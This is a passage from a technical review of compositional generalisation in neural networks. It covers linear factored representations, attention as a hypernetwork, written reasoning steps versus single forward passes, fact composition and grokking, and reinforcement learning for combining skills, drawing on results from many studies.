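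Variety in the training data also changed the networks' internal representations. When training included less than about 10 per cent of the combinations, the properties were hard to recover from the activations, even with a classifier fitted to examples of every combination. From about 25 per cent, such a classifier recovered them almost perfectly, but the network itself still made many errors on new combinations. The activations came close to a sum of one vector for each property only when training included more than about 75 per cent of the combinations.

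In the middle range, then, the properties could be decoded but the network did not generalise reliably. Decodability was closely linked to success in the hyperteacher experiments, but their test of decodability was much harder to pass. Redhardt and colleagues fitted their classifier only on training tasks, so it also had to work on new combinations, whereas Uselis and colleagues fitted theirs on all combinations, including those the network had not trained on.

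### Colour and shape from two combinations each

A representation is linearly factored if the activations for each combination are the sum of one vector per value. For a red circle, this means

f(red circle) = u(red) + u(circle).

Uselis and colleagues prove that with such a representation, a linear classifier trained on two combinations per value can recognise every other combination. The following example has three colours, three shapes and only two activations per image.

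| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (3, 1) | (5, 2) | held out |
| Blue | held out | (3, 4) | (0, 8) |
| Green | (5, 4) | held out | (4, 9) |

To find where a red triangle will be, we start from the red square, subtract the blue square and add the blue triangle:

(5, 2) − (3, 4) + (0, 8) = (2, 6).

The first two terms replace blue with red, because the square cancels out. The same method gives (1, 3) for the blue circle and (7, 5) for the green square. A classifier can therefore account for the held-out combinations without training on images of them. One of the datasets has 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, so 120 combinations would be enough to work out the other 3,480.

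The proof arranges the training combinations in a ring, as in the table, and this matters as much as having two combinations for each value. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. Red and blue appear only with circles and squares, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars. Each value still has two combinations, but connected support is missing, so no chain of additions and subtractions leads from the known combinations to a red triangle. In the three-by-three example, any five of the six training combinations would be enough, because they still link all the colours and shapes.

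The vectors must also point in enough independent directions. If changing red to blue had the same effect as changing a square to a triangle, a red triangle and a blue square would have identical activations, and no classifier could separate them. For three colours and three shapes, the theorem requires five independent directions, so the two activations in the example are too few to satisfy it, though they do show the arithmetic.

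Large pretrained networks only partly meet the conditions. Uselis and colleagues applied this method to CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and to DINO networks, which learned from images without labels. On every dataset, the best network identified at least one property in new combinations with over 90 per cent accuracy, but no network was reliable on all of them. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on properties related to shape.

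### What training does with a fixed representation

The theorem shows that a good classifier exists, but ordinary training may find a different one. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied this problem for kernel models, which keep their representation fixed and learn only a weighted sum of its features. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so a red circle is as similar to a red square as to a blue circle.

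They proved that such a model treats new combinations in a restricted way. For an input with two parts, its output on a training combination is

f₁(first part) + f₂(second part) + f₁₂(both parts),

but on a new combination, the last term disappears. With more parts, the model can also use any smaller combination that occurred in training. It can fit any training set, but it can generalise only if the right answers for new combinations are sums of this kind.

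This rules out, for example, deciding whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A and C are in one group, D and F are in another, and the correct output is 1 for the same group and 0 for different groups. To be right on four new pairs, the model's outputs for A with C and D with F must add up to 2, while those for A with F and D with C must add up to 0. But both totals equal f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F), so the model can't get all four right. People can infer group membership through a third item, for example by concluding that A goes with C because A goes with B and B goes with C.

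Even when the correct answers are sums, training can distort them. Lippl and Stachenfeld call one such distortion a memorisation leak. In their addition task, each part stands for a number, and the training set contains every pair in which at least one part comes from a chosen set of p numbers. Training gives part of the credit for each answer to the feature for the whole pair, which is no use for a new pair. The model's answers for new pairs are then the true sums multiplied by

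m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S measures how strongly the representation encodes single parts, up to a maximum of ½. If S is 0.4 and only pairs containing 0 are in training, m is 0.67, and the model's answer for 3 + 4 is about 4.7. If p is 5, its answer is about 6.4.

The other distortion is a shortcut. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features gives the answer. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted the answer in two-thirds of the training examples. Some models relied on the context signal, memorised the exceptions and got every new combination wrong.

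Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary deep networks on image versions of these tasks. The networks' answers for new sums were also too small, but became more accurate with more varied training. The networks did worse than chance on the hardest version of the context task. But they can change their representations during training, so the theorem does not limit them in the same way. For example, Redhardt and colleagues' student networks learned to multiply the weights by the input, which a sum of separate values for the task and the input can't do.

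### Attention as a hypernetwork

Transformers may contain something close to Schug and colleagues' hypernetwork already. In an attention layer, each position in a sequence collects information from other positions through several heads. Each head has its own weight matrices and gives every pair of positions a score. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, rearranged the standard formula so that the output at position q is

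Σₖ (a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + … + a_HW_H) xₖ,

where xₖ is the activation vector at position k, each W combines the matrices of one head, and each a is that head's score for positions q and k. The part in brackets has the same form as the hyperteacher's sum. The heads are like modules, and the scores are the amounts in which the layer mixes them.

This is an exact identity, so it holds whether or not a trained network uses its heads in this way. To find out whether trained networks do, the researchers trained transformers on a symbolic version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern. Each panel contains four numbers from 0 to 7, and each number follows one of eight rules across a row. Under the addition rule, for example, 3 and 6 are followed by 1, because 9 is 1 modulo 8. The network had to infer the rules from eight panels and predict the ninth. The researchers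 held out a quarter of the rule combinations from training.

With enough data and large enough networks, transformers solved about 80 per cent of problems with new combinations of rules. A linear classifier trained on the scores from familiar combinations could often identify which rule was needed in new ones, especially from the scores in later layers. Addition and subtraction had similar patterns of scores, which suggests that the network used much the same operation for both.

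Two changes to the design support this interpretation. With only one head, the layer could rescale a single matrix but couldn't mix several, and accuracy on new combinations fell. Schug and colleagues also put a ReLU between the two matrices that the heads jointly produce, so that each mixture could compute a more complex function. Accuracy on new combinations rose, most clearly for small networks and limited data. But this version also normalised the scores differently, and in a related task on logic functions, the improvement required both the ReLU and the different normalisation.

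On the logic task, transformers handled new combinations of terms seen in training, but none could solve tasks with new terms, even though those terms used the same basic operations.

### Homomorphism error

Linear decodability measures whether the parts can be read from the activations. In *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, An and Du (2026) measured whether the activations for a whole phrase can be predicted from those for its parts. They fitted small functions to make this prediction and called the average squared error the homomorphism error. The error is low if "twice" changes the activations for "jump" and "walk" in the same systematic way. Some of the fitted functions are nonlinear, so a low error does not require linear structure.

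They trained small transformers on commands similar to SCAN's, with at most two actions, and tested them on commands with five to 12. In one experiment, they inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo", into the training commands. As they added more of these words, the homomorphism error for "twice" and "thrice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy fell from about 47 to 42 per cent. A curve fitted to these results had an R² of 0.73.

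This is a fairly close fit, but the differences it explains span only five percentage points. The curve was also quadratic or cubic, which can fit data closely more easily than a straight line can. Changing the number of layers from one to ten had little effect on either measure, so this experiment adds almost no evidence of a link.

### Cause or accompaniment

Linear structure and success could rise together without one causing the other, because most of these experiments changed the training data or the size of the network, and either change could affect both. In the image classifiers, the link is also partly due to their design. Their last layer is linear, so a network that classifies colours correctly in new combinations must have activations from which a linear map can recover the colour. The hyperteacher results are more informative in this respect, because the students never had to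 output the amounts.

A later theorem derives linear structure from successful generalisation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) considers linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on properties with two values each. The theorem assumes that a classifier trained on any permitted set of combinations recognises all the others, and that the predicted probabilities for every image are exactly the same whichever permitted set was used. For three properties, one rule permits any five of the eight combinations. Under these conditions, the representation must be a sum of one vector per property, and changing different properties must move it in directions at right angles to each other.

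The last requirement is very strong, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. A network trained once on one dataset can recognise every new combination without satisfying this requirement. The researchers found only partial linear structure in CLIP, DINO and the related network SigLIP, but networks with more linear structure did better on unseen combinations.

Their earlier experiments show that useful information can also take a nonlinear form. When a large DINO network had examples of 93 per cent of the combinations of two properties in a set of artificial shapes, a linear classifier on its activations got 86 per cent of the new combinations right, and a classifier with two hidden layers got 95 per cent. This does not contradict the theorem, since the hidden layers may have made the information linear before the final step. So weak linear structure in one layer doesn't show that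 the whole system will fail.

A more direct test for a causal effect is to change the structure and see whether accuracy changes. An and Du did this by adding the homomorphism error to the training objective as a penalty. The penalised networks had lower homomorphism error and higher accuracy on the longer commands than unpenalised networks with the same random seeds and amounts of noise. A difference in accuracy this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

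However, the penalty may have improved the networks without making them more compositional. It uses a function that receives the activations for both words, such as "jump" and "twice", and has to predict their average. A function that averaged its inputs would have no error, whether or not the network had learned what "twice" does. The improvement could therefore come from a side effect of the penalty, such as smaller activations.

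## One forward pass or written intermediate steps

A transformer produces each token in one forward pass, which takes the input once through a fixed stack of layers. To evaluate "add 3, then double" on the digit 4, a direct model has to carry out both operations in the pass that produces its answer. A step-by-step model writes 7 in one pass, reads that 7 as part of its input, and writes 4 in the next. The direct model has the harder problem, even when both models have the same design and number of weights.

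Ramesh and colleagues trace the difficulty to the order of the layers. In a forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. For "add 3, then double", the network must add at a lower layer and double at a higher one, and for "double, then add 3" it must do the reverse. A network with one copy of each operation can therefore handle only one of the two orders. To handle both, it could also learn to add 3 at a layer above the doubling, but that layer has its own weights and must learn the operation from scratch. A step-by-step model can handle both orders with one copy of each operation, because every intermediate result starts again at the bottom layer. Ramesh and colleagues estimate that a direct model needs more training sequences than a step-by-step model, by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence.

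### Twenty-one functions in five positions

Their 2023 experiment set the pattern for later comparisons of the two formats. Each example contained the names of five functions from the set of 21 described earlier (four for each position, plus the identity) and a string of six tokens from an alphabet of ten. Every function replaced each token according to a fixed table. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 100,000 examples from a limited set of function sequences. The score was the percentage of correct tokens in the final string, so random guessing would score about 10 per cent.

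The main test used the 3,125 in-order sequences, in which every function stays in its usual position.

| Format | Function sequences in training | Result on in-order sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | the 21 functions one at a time | fails |
| Step-by-step | the same, plus 10 in-order sequences | nearly perfect |
| Step-by-step | about 100 random in-order sequences | nearly perfect |
| Direct | 2,000 random in-order sequences | fails |

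The failure in the first row is surprising, because this model had practised every function, with the identity in the other four positions, and written out every step. Unfamiliar intermediate strings can't explain it, since replacing the tokens of a random string gives another random string. The model had learned each function but had no reliable procedure for applying one after another, and ten examples of real sequences were enough to teach it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found something similar for sums of waves, which a network had to infer from examples in its input. After training on five single waves, the network's average squared error on sums was 0.067. When one sum replaced the fifth wave in training, the error fell to 0.004.

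Written steps were not sufficient on their own. LSTMs, an older recurrent design, failed in the same set-up. Transformers trained only on in-order sequences failed on out-of-order ones, which bring the total number of sequences to about 4 million. Ramesh and colleagues measured how far a sequence departs from the usual order by its displacement, the number of places that hold a function from another position. If the five functions come from positions 1, 4, 3, 2 and 5, the displacement is 2. Adding 100 out-of-order sequences to the training set helped, but accuracy still fell as displacement grew, and no training set in this comparison led to success on all 4 million. Writing out the steps lets the network use one copy of a function anywhere in the sequence, but it still has to learn to select that function in an unfamiliar place.

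Direct models did succeed when one function replaced tokens and the other rearranged them. With 25 functions of each kind, training on 250 of the 625 pairs was enough for the model to handle the rest. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this worked because one kind of function acts on the tokens' values and the other on their positions. The result also fits the layer argument. Replacing tokens and then rearranging them gives the same string as the reverse order, so the network needs only one copy of each function. Direct models failed when both functions replaced tokens, but they don't fail on all pairs of the same kind. Ali's direct models, which had only two layers, learned new pairs of permutations with the right weight decay.

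To find out how the step-by-step format works, Ramesh and colleagues examined a single-layer transformer, which also handled in-order sequences. In each transformer layer, attention collects information and a feed-forward network then processes it at each position. When the model was about to write a token, it attended mainly to the name of the next function and the token to apply it to. The researchers also used the model's own output layer to read a provisional answer from the activations at each stage. Accuracy rose sharply after feed-forward parts and rarely after attention. Attention appears to select the function and the feed-forward part to compute it, much like the controller and modules of the compositional recursive learner, although nobody had built this division in. The evidence is observational, since the researchers did not alter either part to see what would change.

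### From short chains to long ones

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, ran a similar comparison with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model with about 4 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on five operations on strings of symbols: reverse, rotate, substitute, duplicate and remove duplicates. Each written step contained the current string and the list of operations still to do. Each training set had about 5,000 steps in total. In the mixed set, the examples that applied five operations in a row used at most two different kinds. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

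| Operations per training example | Written steps | 3 in test | 5 in test | 7 in test | 9 in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 92 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| 3 | yes | 99 | 96 | 89 | 79 |
| 3 and 5 | yes | 100 | 98 | 94 | 90 |
| 1 | no | 11 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | no | 76 | 30 | 11 | 5 |
| 3 and 5 | no | 51 | 27 | 12 | 6 |

The models without written steps had not fully learned to solve even problems of the lengths they were trained on, so a failure to generalise does not fully explain their low scores on longer problems. Each training example also gave them less to learn from, because it included only the final answer.

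The first row shows that a model that has learned its operations can still be unreliable on long chains. If it made mistakes at a constant rate, 92 per cent on three operations would mean about 97 per cent per step, and it would get 77 per cent of the nine-operation problems right. It got only 22 per cent right, so the individual steps must become less reliable in longer problems. One likely reason is that the model was trained only on lists of one operation, while the first step of a nine-operation problem has a list of nine. Training on slightly longer chains removed most of this loss.

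In another test, Liang and colleagues trained models on five operations, one of which appeared only by itself while the other four also appeared in chains of three and five. This resembles the "jump" test in SCAN, which most small networks failed. With written steps, the models scored 67 to 87 per cent on chains of nine operations, depending on which operation had been left out of the training chains. On chains of five they scored 85 to 97 per cent, compared with 17 to 36 per cent without written steps. If the five operations are equally common in the test, about 87 per cent of the nine-operation chains contain the one that was left out, so the models must often have used it correctly in a chain.

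Such a training set lacks connected support, but that matters less here because every intermediate result is a training target, so errors in different modules can't cancel out undetected. Pretraining may also have helped, since Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included examples of reversing and rotating.

The contents of the written steps also matter. When Liang and colleagues omitted the full record of the current string and remaining operations from the steps, average accuracy fell from 85 to 68 per cent on seven operations, but by only about one percentage point on three.

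They also derived a bound on the error of a whole chain from the errors of its steps:

R ≤ (Bk / ln 2)(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T),

where R is the expected loss on the final answer, R₁ to R_T are the expected losses on the T steps when everything before them is correct, k is the number of tokens per step, and B is the largest possible loss on one token. The factor in front does not depend on the number of steps, but the sum usually grows with it. The step losses refer to the steps of the long problem. If training steps differ from those, as they do when every training list has one operation, the bound gains an extra term for each step. So the chain as a whole can be new, but the guarantee is useful only if its individual steps are familiar.

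### What fits into one pass

One forward pass can do more steps than the network has layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task* by having networks combine sequences of rotations drawn from a set of 60, where the order matters. They trained models to answer in one pass, with the correct running result as a target at every position. A network with two layers stayed correct for about the first 8 rotations, one with four layers for about 30, and one with eight layers for about 110. Networks that wrote the running result after every rotation were correct at every length tested, up to 128.

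A network can apply more operations than it has layers by combining steps in parallel. For the sequence "add 3, double, negate, add 3", one layer can compute what the first two operations together do to each of the ten digits (2x + 6) and, at the same time, what the last two do (−x + 3). The next layer looks up the first result in the second table. Starting from 4, the first half gives 4 and the second half gives 9, which is the correct answer. Each further layer doubles the length of sequence the network can handle, but the network has to keep whole tables of results instead of a single digit.

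Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied whether training can find such a solution. Their problems alternate between permutations given in the input and permutations that the network has to learn, which are the same in every problem. As an analogous example in words, suppose a network is told that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and is then asked when John plays. It has to get the link between quarterback and football from its weights. A k-fold problem has k permutations of each kind, and Wang and colleagues construct a transformer that solves it with log₂ k + 1 layers. For k = 16, the transformer composes 32 permutations in five layers.

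Learning this solution from k-fold examples alone is much harder. The paper proves that a broad class of learning methods, often used as a model of gradient descent, needs a number of examples or computations that grows like N raised to a multiple of k, where N is the number of items. This is because a partly correct solution gives answers almost unrelated to the right ones, so the learner gets no sign that it is getting closer. About kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations, but these methods can't extract it efficiently.

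Including easier examples in training removes the obstacle. If training starts with 1-fold problems and moves on to 2-fold, 4-fold and so on, the number of examples needed grows only polynomially with k and N, because each layer learns to combine results that the layer below already produces. Mixing all the lengths from the start also works. A layer receives a useful training signal only once the layer below has learned its part, so the layers still learn in order. In the experiments, a five-layer network learned 16-fold composition of five items in five stages.

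For these results, Wang, Nichani and colleagues simplified the transformer and fixed some of its weights to suit the solution. But a standard transformer showed the same contrast on 4-fold problems. It learned them from 100,000 mixed examples but failed when all the examples were 4-fold. These tests use new permutations in the input but keep the learned ones in the same order, so they don't show that a direct model can rearrange what it has learned.

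### Combining two facts

Language models face a similar problem when they have to combine facts stored in their weights. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of working out when Barack's wife was born from the facts that his wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Wang, Yue and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented single facts and many of the two-step facts that follow from them. They had the network learn 5 per cent of the single facts individually but never in combination.

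The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 training steps, but at that point it got at most 9 per cent of the new two-step facts right. Its accuracy became almost perfect only after about 50 times as much training. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. It covered only new combinations of facts that had appeared in other combinations. For combinations of facts that had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

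To find the reason, Wang, Yue and colleagues replaced activations inside the network and observed which replacements changed the answer. The lower layers retrieved the first fact and passed on "Michelle", which the upper layers used to retrieve the second. The upper layers therefore needed their own copy of every fact used as a second step, and nothing in training caused them to store facts that were never used that way. Ramesh and colleagues describe the same layer problem for functions. When Wang, Yue and colleagues made the upper four layers reuse the weights of the lower four, the network began to succeed on the set-aside facts too, though more slowly.

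A second task supports this explanation. When the network compared two people's ages, it could retrieve both ages in parallel in the lower layers, and it succeeded even with facts that had appeared only individually in training.

The amount each solution has to store also helps explain the delay. In one setting, training contained about 274,000 two-step facts. A network that memorises them has to store more than 300,000 facts, including the single facts, while one that composes needs at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay gradually favours the smaller solution. Stronger weight decay and a higher proportion of two-step facts both made the switch to composing happen sooner. When two-step facts outnumbered single facts by 18 to 1, the network reached 97 per cent on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data.

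In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to a shared-weight network that had already learned to combine old ones. The network could often use a new fact as the first step straight away. When the new fact came second, the correct intermediate entity appeared in the activations but the network still failed to give the answer, so the missing copy is not the only obstacle. They also found a training set that produced a network with high accuracy on unseen combinations, even though the intermediate entity never appeared in its middle layers. That network later failed to combine new facts with old ones, a difference the original test had not revealed.

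### *Faith and Fate* and later results

The best-known case against transformers on such tasks is *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59 per cent of three-digit multiplications right. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplications, GPT-3 was almost perfect at the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps did not help with larger problems, and neither did two much longer training runs, which together cost $90,000.

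Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models mostly matched pieces of a calculation to pieces from training. The computations behind correct answers had appeared in training more often than those behind wrong ones. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size absent from training, 82 per cent of the correct final answers came after written steps that contained at least one error.

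They also argued that mistakes must accumulate. If each of n steps fails independently with probability ε and every step must be right, the chance of success is at most about (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1 per cent, a hundred steps succeed 37 per cent of the time. If a wrong result can return to the right track with probability c at each step, the long-run chance of success is at most

c / (c + ε).

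With ε at 1 per cent and c at 0.1 per cent, this is 9 per cent. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the two rates, which are not fixed properties of transformers. Lowering the error rate to 0.1 per cent raises the chance of a correct hundred-step calculation to 90 per cent, and a model that checks its work can have a much higher c.

Later results show that written steps can extend a model beyond the sizes it trained on, contrary to an earlier claim. Liang and colleagues trained models on problems with at most five operations, and the models got 90 per cent of nine-operation problems right. The size of each written step also matters. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), small transformers learned the separate parts of a long multiplication but failed when they had to add as many as nine terms in one step.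 Breaking long division into single-digit steps raised accuracy from 4 to 60 per cent.

Multiplication in one pass is also possible. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers with written steps, removing a few more steps in each round of training until none were left. It reached 100 per cent accuracy. A network trained only on questions and answers stayed below 1 per cent, even with 12 layers. The successful network computed products of pairs of digits in its first layer, stored them at different positions, and collected the ones it needed in its second. The network trained only on questions and answers learned the first and last digits of the answer but never the middle ones, which depend on many products of digit pairs. Adding the running sum as an extra training target also solved the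 problem, so the failure came from the training method rather than a limit on what one pass can compute.

The difference between one pass and many still matters in larger models. He, Fan and colleagues had four models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights write out their full reasoning on mathematics problems, then replaced the reasoning with filler text and made the models answer immediately. The accuracy of the largest, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points for any model, because one of the sentences usually already contained the answer. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, accuracy without the written reasoning ranged from 13 to 33 per cent and was highest for the largest model. The reasoning added 52 to 60 points, about as much for the largest model as for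 the smaller ones. The same pattern held for Qwen3 models with further training by reward.

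## Language models that learn to combine skills after pretraining

A pretrained language model has many skills, but it may fail at a problem that requires combining several of them. Developers often follow pretraining with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to combine its skills in new ways or only makes the combinations it already uses more frequent.

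The doubt arises because this training can reward only solutions that the model already produces. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation,

where r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one of eight solutions is correct, its advantage is about 2.6, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would produce a correct solution in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight.

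One way to look for new abilities is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes a 2025 result by Yue and colleagues that used this measure. Models trained by reinforcement learning did much better on the first attempt, but the original models often caught up when they had enough attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made rare solutions common. However, no one controlled which combinations of skills appeared in those models' pretraining data.

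### Single functions first, then rewarded pairs

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model skills separately, then rewarded it for combining them. The skills were 25 functions that change strings. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another adds a mirror image of the string to its end. Applying them in that order turns "abb" into "ab" and then "abba", while the reverse order gives "abbbba" and then "aba". The functions had meaningless names, such as func_16, so the model could not guess from the names what they did.

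In the first stage, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 the code of a single function and an input, asked for the output, and kept the correct solutions. They then deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model on about 116,000 of these solutions, so that it had to remember what each function did from its name. Training a model on its own correct solutions is called rejection fine-tuning.

In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. Yuan and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning on one group of functions, with a reward that depended only on the final string, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other group. The model had learned the test functions separately but had never been rewarded for using them. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

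| Second stage | 1 function | 2 functions | 3 functions | 4 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90 | below 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64 | 27 | about 15 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | – | 15 | at most 2.6 | – |

More practice with single functions did not teach the model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found something similar in mathematics, where reinforcement learning on two separate skills usually left a model unable to solve problems that needed both. Rewarding the first model on pairs of functions, by contrast, helped even with longer chains, although it remained unreliable. If its mistakes were independent, 64 per cent accuracy on pairs would imply 80 per cent on each function and 51 per cent on chains of three, but its actual accuracy on chains of three was about half of that 51 per cent.

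The ability also transferred to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 95 + 18 − 14 = 99). A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved about 17 per cent of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on single string functions and pairs, it solved 35 per cent without further training on Countdown. A model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

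Rejection fine-tuning is a weak test of supervised training, because the model learned only from its own correct solutions and initially solved few of the pairs. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tested supervised training on combinations as preparation for reinforcement learning, using chains of four functions from a set of 21. The supervised stage alone gave about 40 per cent accuracy, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 50 per cent. Without the supervised stage, reinforcement learning stayed below 3 per cent, even with twice the token budget.

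### New solutions or better-ranked ones

Yuan and colleagues also compared their models using many attempts per problem. On single functions and pairs, the original model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as in the earlier experiments. On longer chains, the gap widened with more attempts. With five functions, the model trained on single functions and pairs led by 4 percentage points on the first attempt and by about 25 after 1,024 attempts. Reranking the original model's solutions would not produce this widening.

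The models' mistakes changed too. On chains of three, more than half of the original model's answers ignored the composition, for example by applying only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, none of its answers did, and most of the remaining errors came from getting a single function wrong. But the first stage may have caused part of the original failure to compose, because all its training solutions stopped after one function. Reinforcement learning may then have partly restored an ability that the first stage had suppressed.

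Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained their own transformer on chains of simple symbol replacements to avoid the uncertainty about pretraining. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, the model improved quickly at first, then levelled off.

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* found much stronger signs of reranking on the older benchmarks. Reinforcement learning from the start was unstable, so the models first went through supervised training on complete commands and answers. The table gives the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 solved within one, five or ten attempts.

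| Test | Training | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFQ, third MCD split | supervised | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| CFQ, third MCD split | with reinforcement learning | 81.6 | 82.7 | 83.4 |
| SCAN, length | supervised | 11.0 | 20.7 | 23.8 |
| SCAN, length | with reinforcement learning | 18.6 | 21.1 | 23.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the first attempt but made almost no difference when the model had ten attempts. A more detailed reward, with partial credit for the right parts and the right pattern, gave similar results overall. On CFQ and GeoQuery, a set of geography questions, reinforcement learning also reduced the copying of familiar fragments. Wrong answers contained fewer of the three-token sequences common in the training data than they did after supervised training.

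Qu offers a way to reconcile such results. If a model can already perform each skill separately and sometimes produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts, reinforcement learning can make those solutions more frequent. If the model has the skills but never produces a complete solution, there is nothing to reward. In Qu's experiments with small language models, reinforcement learning could fail in this second case even when the model performed every skill reliably, but it became effective after a modest amount of supervised training on combinations.

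This fits the string experiment, where the original model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had correct solutions to reward. The new ability appeared in longer chains, which received no rewards during training.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a limit on what reinforcement learning adds. They trained small models to solve arithmetic problems by working forwards, backwards or both. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models that had already learned both strategies reached at least 95 per cent accuracy by learning which one suited each problem. Models that had learned only one levelled off at 50 to 60 per cent and did not learn the other.

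### Single operations and whole tasks

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on single operations with practice on whole tasks. The problems involved data structures, the ways programs organise data. Given the list [1, 2, 3], a single-operation problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2, counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might ask for the same insertion, then have the model delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

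They trained Qwen3-4B on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested it on lengths up to 30. The composed tasks were of three kinds:

- a chain that repeats one operation, such as insertion
- a chain that mixes insertions and deletions
- a branching task, in which the model summarises parts of a list separately and then merges the summaries.

Practice on single operations helped only slightly with repeated insertions and hardly at all with mixed chains. In the branching task, accuracy soon fell to nearly zero as the lists grew. Practice on whole tasks helped much more, and it left the model about as good at single operations as practising them separately did. Whole-task practice also included more operations in the same number of training steps. But all the models were nearly perfect at the single operations of the branching task, so a lack of practice with them does not explain the failure to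 combine them.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* also found that the shape of a composition affects how well models learn it. Models trained on Countdown handled larger puzzles and new arrangements of operations. They learned balanced expressions before deep, unbalanced ones, and remained weak on expressions with most of the operations nested on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

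He and colleagues explain the difference between the two kinds of practice with a bound on the probability of failing a composed task:

P(failure) ≤ Cε,

where ε is the error rate on single operations in training and C measures how well that training covers the situations in a composed task. To find C, we add up how often each situation occurs across all the steps of a correct solution, divide by its share of the single-operation training, and take the largest result.

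Suppose a task has ten steps and ε is 1 per cent. If the situations occur in the same proportions as in training, C is 10 and the model fails at most 10 per cent of the time. If one situation makes up 20 per cent of the steps but only 2 per cent of training, C is at least 100, and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound does not apply when several branches are ready for the next step, because single-operation training never includes such a choice.

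If every wrong first step makes the final answer wrong, a model's first-step error rate can't exceed its failure rate on the whole task. This assumption does not always hold, because a later operation may hide the error or the model may correct it.

The gains from whole-task practice persisted when the structure of the data changed. The trained model beat the original on both more and less balanced search trees, and on graphs with more or fewer links than those in training, though the gains were smaller for lopsided trees and sparse graphs. When the task required a new skill, such as handling points in two dimensions, the model improved only modestly, and direct training on that task helped much more. In a small test on requests for software tools, practice with single calls again transferred poorly to requests that needed several calls.

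### Agreement and disagreement

The three main sets of experiments support the use of reinforcement learning for composition, but they measured different things.

| | String functions | Data structures | SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is practice on separate skills enough? | no | no | not tested |
| Supervised training | poor even on new pairs | good at familiar lengths, poor on longer tasks | a strong start except on length tests |
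| Effect of more attempts | advantage of reinforcement learning grows on long chains | not measured | advantage almost disappears |

In all three, rewarding only the final answer improved generalisation, but accuracy still fell as compositions grew longer. In the string and data-structure experiments, generalisation improved only when the rewarded problems included combinations.

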